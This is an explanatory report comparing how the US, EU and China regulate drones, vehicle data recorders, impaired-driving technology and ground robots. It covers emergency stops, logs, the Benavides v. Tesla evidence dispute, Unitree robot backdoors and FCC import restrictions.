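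Before the standard, DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024) already told software developers that newly bought aircraft would not take off normally in mainland China without registration details. A police officer told Taiyuan News (2026) that owners of drones bought before May 2026 have until 1 June 2027 to register and activate them. The standard does not apply to drones belonging to the police, customs or emergency services.

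The second standard covers identification in flight. *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper China presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explains that drones must use two channels at once. One is an unencrypted Wi-Fi or Bluetooth broadcast that ordinary phones can receive, as in the United States. The other is the internet reporting that the FAA dropped. Both carry the drone's identity, position and speed, and the controller's location. China uses its own data format, so an app written for the American standard would need changes to read it.

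The internet reports go straight to UOM, the aviation regulator's drone management platform. LexisNexis' *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification* (2026) summarises a notice from the regulator requiring drones to transmit throughout powered flight and to have no function for turning the transmission off. Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones* (2025) adds that the identification system must resist tampering, that a drone may not fly if the system is faulty, and that it must store at least 120 hours of flight data.

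Older drones can meet some of the requirements with an add-on module that weighs less than 35 grams, but every drone within the standard's scope must comply fully from 1 May 2029. The 3.28 million registered drones flew more than 45 million hours in 2025.

The two countries' rules let different people see different things.

| Who is looking | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A passer-by with a phone | Identity code, and the position of the drone and usually the pilot | Much the same, in another format |
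| Police | The same, plus the owner's name through the FAA | Registration and flight information shared through UOM |
| The aviation regulator | The owner's name, but no live feed from the rule | The owner's name and a report at least every second |
| The manufacturer | No required part in identifying the owner | Learns the registration status if it handles activation |

### What Chinese owners can see and contest

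The rules are fairly open. The Interim Regulations are public. TÜV Rheinland's *Draft GB Standard for Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification* reports that China notified the World Trade Organization of the draft identification standard in February 2025, so foreign manufacturers could see it more than a year before it took effect. Owners can look up permitted airspace on UOM, which shows areas open to small drones in blue and areas where flights need approval in white.

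Flight records are much less open to the people they cover. The Interim Regulations require the aviation, police, industry and air traffic authorities to collect information about drones, share it through the platform and keep it secure. They don't limit how long the authorities may keep it. They also give owners no right to see who has looked at their flight records or to correct mistakes, so any such right would have to come from other laws.

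Applications to fly are due by noon on the day before, and the authorities must answer by nine that evening. The regulations require written reasons when officials refuse an operator's certificate, but not when they refuse a single flight. Jiangxi Daily (2026) interviewed a hobbyist who was sometimes told why his applications had been rejected, though he complained that approval was slow. A member of a local aerial photography club said that almost all its requests had succeeded, but that they involved more paperwork. One DJI shop in Nanchang reported that sales had fallen by about 30% in the first four months of the year, while the number of used drones it bought back had doubled. The manager blamed the new rules, although a single shop is weak evidence of their effect on the whole market.

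Flying an unregistered drone can bring a fine of up to 200 yuan (about $28), or between 2,000 and 20,000 yuan in serious cases, according to a notice from the authorities in Ningxia, a region in north-western China, reported by Ma (2026). For serious unauthorised flights in restricted airspace, police can confiscate the drone and detain the pilot. The Interim Regulations contain no appeal procedure, but under China's general administrative law people can challenge a fine in court or ask a higher authority to review it. Officials who abuse their powers under the regulations face disciplinary action, but this may not return the drone to its owner.

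An owner whose drone won't activate because the government system wrongly returns "no record" has a more awkward problem, since nobody has imposed a penalty and there may be no written decision to challenge. The owner would have to work out whether the mistake lay with the register, the manufacturer's server or the drone, and then persuade the responsible party to fix it. The drone could not fly until then.

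## Cars and self-driving vehicles: mandatory data recorders

The most common official control in cars is a recorder that stores data inside the vehicle, unlike the control in drones, which broadcasts their position as they fly. The data is usually read only after a crash, when it can show how fast the car was going or whether its software was steering. Injured people and their families often most want this information, but they may lack the legal right or the technical means to read it. The United States, the EU and China have different rules for these records, and a lawsuit against Tesla shows how hard it can be to obtain a record even when one exists.

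### What an event data recorder stores

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function, usually in the computer that controls the airbags, that saves a few seconds of driving data around a crash. The car continuously writes readings to temporary memory, overwriting the oldest ones. When a crash occurs, the recorder saves the readings in that memory.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has set a format for these recorders since 2006. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a recording starts when an impact reaches a set threshold or when a safety device that cannot be reset, such as an airbag, fires. The threshold is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. That is about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary tyres can produce by braking, so a near miss leaves no record. A collision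 with a pedestrian may not leave one either. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h.

The recorder stores the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the driver was braking. It also stores how abruptly the crash changed the car's speed, whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags fired. The US rule does not require it to store the car's location or anything that identifies the driver.

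Most American recorders have to cover only the last five seconds before a crash, recording each value twice a second. At 100 km/h a car travels 14 metres between readings, and a quick tap on the brake can go unrecorded. A newer requirement raises this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second. It applies to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031. NHTSA's research found that five seconds covered less than 1% of the total event time at intersections, while 20 seconds would capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing one.

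The US does not require cars to have a recorder. The required format applies only to cars that have one, which is over 99% of them, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group. Because recorders are optional, carmakers had some bargaining power. The new requirement was originally due to start in 2027, but the industry's trade association warned that some companies might switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA cited that risk when it delayed the requirement, even though it had estimated that the upgrade would cost no more than $2.20 per car.

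### Recording whether the person or the system was driving

An EDR can show that nobody braked, but not whether the driver or the car was responsible for braking. UN Regulation 157 deals with this for automated lane-keeping systems, which can take over the driving from a person on certain roads. The person can override the system at any time, according to the regulation's text as published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. If the system needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand", and it must be able to stop the car if nobody responds.

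The regulation requires a separate recorder for these changes of control, called a data storage system for automated driving. It makes a dated entry when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or serious fault. The entries also include reasons, such as the driver overriding the system by turning the wheel.

Suppose the log shows a transition demand at 14:31:05, a steering override at 14:31:09 and a collision at 14:31:12. The driver had been in control for about three seconds when the car crashed. Determining whether the system should have detected the danger earlier and given the driver more time would take camera or radar data, which the regulation does not require this recorder to keep.

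According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, though others could use the data to decide who was liable. The group has since moved its guidance on these recorders into annexes of a broader regulation on automated driving.

The US has no equivalent federal standard. A group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to add one to the 2026 rule, but NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of its proposal and would need a separate rulemaking.

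### Who may read the data

The table compares the main rules in force in 2026. The US and EU columns cover ordinary crash recorders, and the Chinese column covers recorders for automated driving.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a recorder compulsory? | No, but one that is fitted must follow the federal format | Yes, in all new cars and vans since July 2024 | Yes, in new models with automated driving since January 2026 |
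| Who may read it? | The owner or lessee, and others under five exceptions | National authorities | The standard covers the technology; access rights depend on other laws |
| With what tool? | One that the manufacturer must make commercially available | Equipment that connects to a standardised interface | Equipment that can export a file in the standard's format |
| On what legal ground? | Ownership, consent, a court order or another exception | EU or national law, for accident research and analysis only | Other laws |

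Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an EDR belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. National Law Review's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns* lists five exceptions under which others may read the data: with a court's authorisation, with the owner's or lessee's recorded consent, for an investigation or inspection under federal law, to help with medical care after a crash, or for safety research that does not identify anyone. Nelson Law's *Who Owns Your Black Box Data?* explains that manufacturers must also make sure a retrieval tool is on the market, so an owner can hire an independent expert.

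Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that takes over a wrecked car might therefore be able to authorise access to data that count against the driver. The IEEE group also warned that outsiders could obtain or delete data through the car's diagnostic port, and suggested locking the data with a digital key. NHTSA did not adopt this suggestion, so owners depend mainly on the law to prevent unauthorised access.

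The EU's Regulation 2019/2144 gives more weight to anonymity. Drivers cannot switch the recorder off, and it may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the car or its owner. Authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, including the approval of vehicle systems. The anonymity is useful once the data are in a research database, but an investigator who downloads them directly from a wrecked car knows whose car it is. The regulation does not expressly give the owner or an injured person a right of access, so they would need to rely on other laws. It also does not make clear whether "accident analysis" includes determining liability.

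A separate part of the regulation requires recorders in automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last consolidated in March 2026, contains the detailed approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

China's rules for automated driving require more recording. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024) defines two types of recorder. Type I saves data from particular events, including crashes and any time the automated system commands braking harder than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. It can therefore capture some near misses that an American EDR would not. Type II also records continuously while the system is driving. Cars and light vans may have either type, but buses and heavier trucks must have Type II. Both types must keep the data in permanent memory inside the vehicle.

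SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the purpose as supporting regulation, determining liability and analysing the causes of accidents. Determining liability is an explicit aim in China, whereas the UN group treated it as a secondary use. A standard for hardware and file formats doesn't settle whether an injured pedestrian can demand the recorded data, or whether the manufacturer can read it before the police do.

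### Benavides v. Tesla: the data that were on the server

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

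The plaintiffs wanted a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which contains camera video and data from the car's systems. Tesla can use it to make an augmented video that shows what the car detected and what it planned to do. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, received a confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice for Teslas.

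The police tried to get the data first. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs* (2025), which is based on trial transcripts, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Tesla then sent him call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 the investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted.

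The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla produced some video and logs but said it had searched its servers under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found no snapshot. It concluded that the car had never sent one. Two hearings in 2024 did not produce the snapshot.

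The plaintiffs then recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol, which still had them. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The hacker objected that this could overwrite the evidence. In October 2024, working from a forensic copy, he found the deleted data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

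Electrek calls this a cover-up, but the judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data. She did order Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer said that the company had been "clumsy". Some of the evidence fits that explanation poorly, including an Autopilot engineer's testimony that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's central database. But if Tesla had wanted to destroy the file, it presumably would not still have had it years later.

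The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. In the augmented video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs pointed out that the car had planned a path straight through the parked truck and had not warned McGee that the road was ending. According to Electrek, Autopilot's steering function stayed on even though the map data marked the area as restricted for it.

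In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict, although Tesla's post-trial motion called the matter irrelevant. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, still listed the case as pending in August 2026 on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

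### A duty to record and a power to obtain the record

McGee's Tesla recorded far more than American law required. An ordinary EDR would have shown his speed and braking, but not what the cameras captured or Autopilot's planned actions. The Benavides family needed a way to find out that the snapshot existed and make Tesla hand it over. A stricter duty to record would not have helped them, because the car had already recorded it.

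The Driver Privacy Act was of little use here. It applies to data held in an event data recorder (EDR), so it does not appear to cover a much richer file on a manufacturer's server. Even the EDR data belonged to McGee, so the people his car had hit would have needed his consent or a court order to get it. The EU regulation would have given the police a clearer way to get the ordinary crash data, but it provides none for the family.

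China's requirement to keep data in the vehicle's permanent memory would address one problem in this case, which is that the Tesla discarded its own copy after uploading it. GB 44497-2024 does not cover driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. A separate Chinese standard for such systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has its own data-recording requirements, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

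A court could compel Tesla to produce evidence, but this power works badly if the company says the evidence doesn't exist and nobody outside can check. The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the computers for five years and a hacker knew how to read them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. Better protection against thieves and tampering can therefore also stop an independent expert from testing the manufacturer's account.

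A law could reduce this dependence on luck by requiring manufacturers to preserve everything a car uploads after a serious crash, tell investigators which files exist, and supply a tool for reading the copy in the car. American manufacturers already have to make such a tool available for EDRs, so extending the duty to data from driver-assistance systems would be a modest step.

The trial also made public much about how Tesla handles crash data that a confidential settlement would probably have kept private. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon said that Tesla had offered them such a settlement and that they refused it because they wanted people to know what had happened. Tesla declined to comment on this.

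### Should a car be able to stop an impaired driver?

Congress has also ordered a control that could stop someone from driving, whereas a recorder only affects a driver after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law gave NHTSA three years to issue a safety standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. The technology can monitor how a person drives, measure their blood alcohol, or both. It must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube, and be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" if it detects impairment.

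Critics call this a kill switch. CBT News' *Government kill switch in your next car* objects that a car could prevent someone from driving, without a warrant or due process and with no guaranteed way to reverse the decision. Others worry about surveillance, false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency.

The usual reply is that nobody could stop the car from outside. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found no mention of a "kill switch" in the law. A spokesperson for the programme developing the technology told PolitiFact that the police and other third parties would have no access to the system or its results. The law requires no remote trigger, so this is a good answer to claims that officials could disable cars remotely. But it doesn't address the complaint about due process, because a driver whose car won't start still has no way to contest the decision. The spokesperson's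 assurance also covers only one programme's plans, and other manufacturers may allow outside access unless NHTSA's rule forbids it.

False alarms could be a serious problem even if they were rare. Suppose the technology wrongly blocked one sober trip in 10,000. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would be stranded about once a decade, but 200 million such drivers would have 20 million false lockouts a year. Some of those drivers would be on their way to a hospital. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) states that alcohol-impaired driving remains a leading cause of road deaths in the US. Failing to detect drunk drivers would therefore also lead to deaths. A rule could let the car limit its speed instead of refusing to start, or provide an emergency override that leaves a record.

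NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for issuing the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie to cut off funding for it, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). Kelley Blue Book's *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline* (2026) reported that the requirement was expected to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027. The law gives manufacturers two to three years to comply after NHTSA issues the final rule, so not every new car would have the technology at once.

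That rule will also have to cover the results of the checks. A driver who wants to dispute a lockout would need a record of what the car measured, but an insurer, an employer or a prosecutor could use the same record. The Driver Privacy Act would probably not protect it, because a lockout isn't a crash and the result doesn't have to be stored in the event data recorder.

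## Ground robots: emergency stops, safety logs and import bans

Ground robots include humanoids, four-legged machines and wheeled carriers that move around warehouses, shops and homes. They often work within arm's reach of people, so their most familiar control is a button that stops them. The EU is adding rules on safety logs and remote supervision. In July 2026 the United States instead barred most new foreign-made models from its market.

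### What the EU will require from January 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers nearly all machinery and replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027. According to van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software company Solid Sands, the regulation sets mandatory safety requirements for software and AI functions that the old directive addressed only indirectly. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 lists one amendment, a 2024 regulation on goods needed in a crisis.

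Some robots fall outside the regulation. Article 2 excludes machines designed for the military or police, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The maker of a humanoid sold only for housework might argue that the robot is a household appliance, but an authority could reasonably doubt that a walking machine as heavy as an adult qualifies.

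Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode. Once pressed, it must keep the stop command active until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Under the regulation, the emergency stop is a backup to other protection, so a manufacturer can't use it to make up for a robot's failure to detect people.

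Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess a robot that uses self-evolving machine learning for its safety functions, because Part A of Annex I lists such machines among those subject to the strictest procedures.

### A button on the robot and a stop sent over a network

A traditional stop button opens an electrical circuit, which makes the safety system stop the motors. Anyone nearby can press it, and it needs no password or network connection. A good design also doesn't depend on the software that decides what the robot does.

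A remote stop has more steps.

1. A supervisor sees a problem on a screen and gives the stop command.
2. The command travels over the network to the robot.
3. The robot checks that the command came from someone with permission.
4. The robot's control system stops the motors.

If any step fails, the robot keeps moving. To prevent this, engineers often have the supervisor's equipment send a regular signal and make the robot stop if the signal stops arriving. However, a short network fault can also stop the robot. Waiting longer before stopping reduces these false alarms but delays real stops. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second and waits half a second for a missing signal will travel 75 centimetres before it begins to brake.

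The regulation doesn't prescribe this technique, but section 1.2.6 requires that losing the network connection not create a dangerous situation. In particular, a lost connection must not prevent the machine from stopping once it has received the stop command.

Section 3.2.4 covers autonomous mobile machines that a person supervises from a distance. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or through equipment such as cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that need a response. A machine that needs this supervisory function must not operate when the function is inactive.

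These limits make it harder for a supervisor to misuse the controls, but a remote stop still gives power to people whom bystanders cannot see. A shop customer can see who pressed a button on a robot, but would have no way of knowing whether the shop, a contractor or the manufacturer had stopped it over the internet. The stop and supervision requirements don't oblige the manufacturer to publish a list of who can stop the robot remotely.

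Remote control also needs a network connection to the robot, which an attacker may be able to use. A safe design therefore keeps a local stop button that works even if an attacker has taken over that connection.

### Why stopping a balancing robot can be dangerous

A robot arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safer when its motors lose power, since brakes can hold its joints in place. But a humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its legs, so it may fall without power.

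The fall can do serious harm. Suppose a 60 kg robot, 1.7 metres tall, falls stiffly, like a pole of even thickness. Its top hits the ground at v = √(3gL), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the robot's height, so the speed is √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). The fall releases about 500 joules, roughly the same as dropping a 10 kg weight from five metres. A robot whose knees buckle would probably land more gently, but it could still crush a child or block an escape route.

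IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

| Category | What the machine does | Likely result for a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | It collapses |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts the power | It can crouch or sit down first |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | It stands still and continues to balance |

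Under that standard an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 1 seems better for most humanoids, but to sit down safely the robot needs working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason someone pressed the button. The robot also keeps moving for another second or two, perhaps while gripping somebody's arm. A designer can reduce the risk by cutting the power automatically if the robot hasn't reached a stable position within a set time.

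The EU regulation leaves room for such designs. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger or allow protective movements, which could include sitting down. For ordinary pauses, section 1.2.4.2 allows a stop that leaves the motors powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Meanwhile, a manufacturer can make the robot lighter and slower or keep it away from people, but should test how it falls as well as how it walks. A buyer should ask what each stop control does, since identical red buttons might make two humanoids behave very differently.

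### What the logs contain and who can demand them

The regulation gives national authorities three kinds of evidence about how a robot's safety functions work.

| Record | What it covers | How long it must last | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software log | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | Annex III, section 1.2.1 |
| Decision log | Safety-related decisions by software in robots with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection | Annex III, section 1.2.1 |
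| Technical documentation | The design, including source code or programming logic where relevant | At least 10 years after the machine goes on the market | Article 10(3) |

Suppose a warehouse robot with learned behaviour strikes a worker in March 2027. The software log could show that the manufacturer had updated the safety software a week earlier. The decision log might show whether the robot detected the worker and how its safety system responded. But by April 2028 the regulation would no longer require anyone to keep the decision data, and a dispute over a serious injury can easily last longer than that.

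An authority must give reasons when it requests the logs, and both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the requirements of Annex III. The regulation gives no right of access to the injured worker, the employer or a journalist. The EU's rules on vehicle recorders similarly favour the authorities over the people involved in a crash.

The worker may have another way to get the logs. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer might object that the machinery regulation reserves the logs for another purpose. If that argument succeeded, the worker could lose access to the best evidence of what the robot did.

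Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance with the safety requirements. Article 3 defines source code as the "currently installed version" of the software. If the manufacturer has replaced the software since an accident, the current code may not contain the fault. Investigators could see the change in the software log, but they would still need the old version. Manufacturers would be wise to keep every release so they can defend themselves, even if the definition doesn't clearly require it.

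Much of the practical detail will come from technical standards. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes a draft standard, prEN 50742, on protecting machines from tampering and corrupted software. The draft covers the tracing log and how to collect evidence, and it links its provisions to Annex III. The regulation is free to read, but standards of this kind are usually sold, so a worker who wants to know what a proper log should contain may have to buy a copy.

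### San Mateo County's robot permits

On 11 August 2026 the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, California, unanimously adopted a resolution on commercial humanoid robots. According to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, the resolution directed county staff to draft an ordinance, which the board would then have to pass. The resolution did not yet bind any business, although ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) described the result as "new requirements", including permits and emergency kill switches.

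A proposal by county supervisor Ray Mueller would require permit applicants' robots to have a kill switch, no active recalls and no pattern of catastrophic failure, and to meet standards for sanitation and disability access (Cartwright 2026, *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*). A trained person would have to supervise each robot on site at all times.

That person would be the obvious one to use the kill switch, though the list doesn't specify who may trigger it or whether it must be a physical button. KQED mentions Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company whose cleaning robots already work under remote operators for $30 an hour. If the county accepted a remote stop, people in the building might have no way to use it. If the county required a button, it would also have to decide whether pressing it should make the robot collapse or sit down.

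Mueller was particularly concerned about fires. A damaged lithium-ion battery can go into thermal runaway, in which heat from one part of the battery sets off the next. A firefighters' union spokesperson told the board that such fires burn hotter and release more toxins than ordinary ones. Mueller proposed using permit fees to buy specialised firefighting equipment. Fire crews could also use a permit register to find out which buildings contain robots and what batteries the robots use, but only if the county shares it with them before they arrive.

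On 15 September the supervisors voted 4–0 to advance a revised ordinance that would apply only in unincorporated areas, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Most of the county's residents live in cities, which the ordinance wouldn't cover. However, it would cover more kinds of robot than the earlier proposal, including robots that don't look human. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), it would apply to robots with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, cameras or other sensors, and some autonomy, in places open to workers or the public.

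Businesses would have to disclose information about the robot's safety and manufacturer. They would also have to plan for any workers it replaced, by offering them another job with at least equal pay, giving them 60 days' notice with severance, or paying into a county retraining fund. The ordinance was still awaiting final adoption in mid-September and would take effect 30 days after adoption. Neither news account of the September vote mentions a kill switch, so it is unclear whether the ordinance includes that idea.

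Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids are at least 10 years from doing practical tasks, partly because there is too little data to train them. He still thought it reasonable to start considering legislation. A permit system would let the county learn about early deployments while there are few of them. Mueller called such data "like gold to public agencies". The data would be even more useful if the county published accident and emergency-stop figures, since neighbouring cities and future buyers could also learn from them.

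### Chinese standards and the question of what is mandatory

In February 2026 a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released the *Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition)*, a national framework for standards on matters from components to safety and ethics. "Embodied intelligence" means AI that controls a physical body. The framework guides the people who write standards and does not itself impose duties on manufacturers.

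Chinese national standards coded "GB" are mandatory, such as the ones for drones and automated vehicles, while those coded "GB/T" are recommended. A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid if public buyers require it or a regulation refers to it.

The same distinction applies to any scheme that gives each robot an identity code or records it from factory to scrapyard. A voluntary register can help an owner prove where a used robot came from and help a manufacturer organise a recall. A mandatory one could also let officials trace every owner. China's drone rules go further, since a new drone will not fly until its owner has registered it. An identity code on a humanoid would make such a lock easier to add, though it does not create one by itself.

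### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, makes some of the most widely used four-legged and humanoid robots. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that its Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote access service. When the robot had an internet connection, it contacted a cloud service in China. Someone with the right key to that service could connect to the robot through it and take control.

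According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*, Go1 robots with this function turned up on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. Other devices on those networks were also at risk, because an intruder who controls a robot can try to reach them.

The service fits the definition of a backdoor, whatever Unitree meant it for. A manufacturer might install one for customer support and forget to remove or document it, but the owner is still exposed. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's tunnel service, and that its later robots used a more secure design. That doesn't explain why owners hadn't been told the service existed.

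Later that year Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw, in the Bluetooth connection of several newer models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. It let someone nearby gain full control of a robot. An infected robot could then attack other robots within range. The researchers went public after Unitree stopped answering them. The company then publicly acknowledged the security problems and said it had completed most of the fixes.

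The Bluetooth flaw looks like bad security engineering, which can happen at manufacturers in any country. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, raised a different concern in September 2025, when they reported that a G1 humanoid was sending information about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the owner. Such information can help a manufacturer with maintenance, much as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does for chips, but Nvidia's customers knowingly install that tool.

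The evidence about Unitree's robots is much stronger than in the dispute over Nvidia's H20, because outsiders could test the robots without the maker's help, as they had with DJI's drones. The findings show what particular Unitree models did at the time, but not that the Chinese government used the access or that every Unitree robot behaves the same way.

### The American import restriction

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that use radio. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Listed equipment can't receive the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them.

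The decision came from a group of agencies convened by the White House. The group sent its findings to the FCC on 27 July, and the FCC concluded that the law required it to list the equipment, which it did the next day (FCC, 2026). The agencies warned that networked robots could collect data for foreign intelligence services, and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". They also objected to dependence on foreign suppliers, a concern that would remain even if every imported robot were secure.

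According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade blog, an advanced robotic device is a machine that moves on the ground, operates at least partly by itself, and has networked sensors and software that control its navigation or data collection. Humanoids and robot dogs are obvious examples. Conventus Law also lists obstacle avoidance and navigation among the qualifying abilities, so a networked robot vacuum cleaner may qualify too, unless an exclusion covers it.

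The exclusions include connected vehicles, regulated medical devices, drones (which have their own entry on the list) and fixed robots such as factory arms. Humanoid Guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models* also lists robots under 4.4 pounds (2 kg) as excluded.

A robot is "foreign-produced" unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Robots built in Germany or Japan are therefore foreign-produced. So is a robot that a company in Ohio builds from $10,000 of components if only $6,000 of them are American, because the American share is 60%.

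A foreign producer can ask the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, for a conditional approval. Applicants must disclose their owners, factories and supply chains, among other things, and provide a plan, with dates, for moving manufacturing to the United States. The approval process could include a serious technical examination, but a relocation plan doesn't help determine whether a robot contains a backdoor, and requiring one makes the restriction look partly like industrial policy.

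The restriction covers new models and leaves previously authorised ones on the market. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes an FCC notice that allows the older models to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Cutting off updates would have left known flaws unrepaired. But an update also lets a manufacturer change what the robot does, so the FCC has accepted for more than two years a form of the remote access that the government warned about in its findings. If the permission then lapsed, owners would be left with robots that no longer received software repairs and that they might not be able to use safely.

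Congress has considered a narrower measure, the GUARD Act, which would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. The House included it in its July version of the annual defence bill. The act would not affect private buyers or robots from allied countries. A ban this limited is easier to justify on security grounds alone, because military buildings hold more sensitive information than most shops and the government would be restricting only its own purchases.

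### Whether country of origin can replace inspection

The best argument for excluding robots by origin is that an update can add remote access after a robot has passed inspection. A foreign government might be able to order the manufacturer to send such an update, and an American court would have little power to stop it. Exclusion removes the manufacturer from the market, so nobody has to review each update.

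This is a good argument about manufacturers under the control of a hostile government, but a much weaker one for a rule that treats a German robot like a Chinese one. It also doesn't fit the FCC's notice, which explicitly identifies robots by place of production rather than by company. A Chinese-owned manufacturer could apparently avoid the listing by building robots in the United States with enough American parts, even if its engineers in Hangzhou wrote the updates. Other laws might still restrict the manufacturer.

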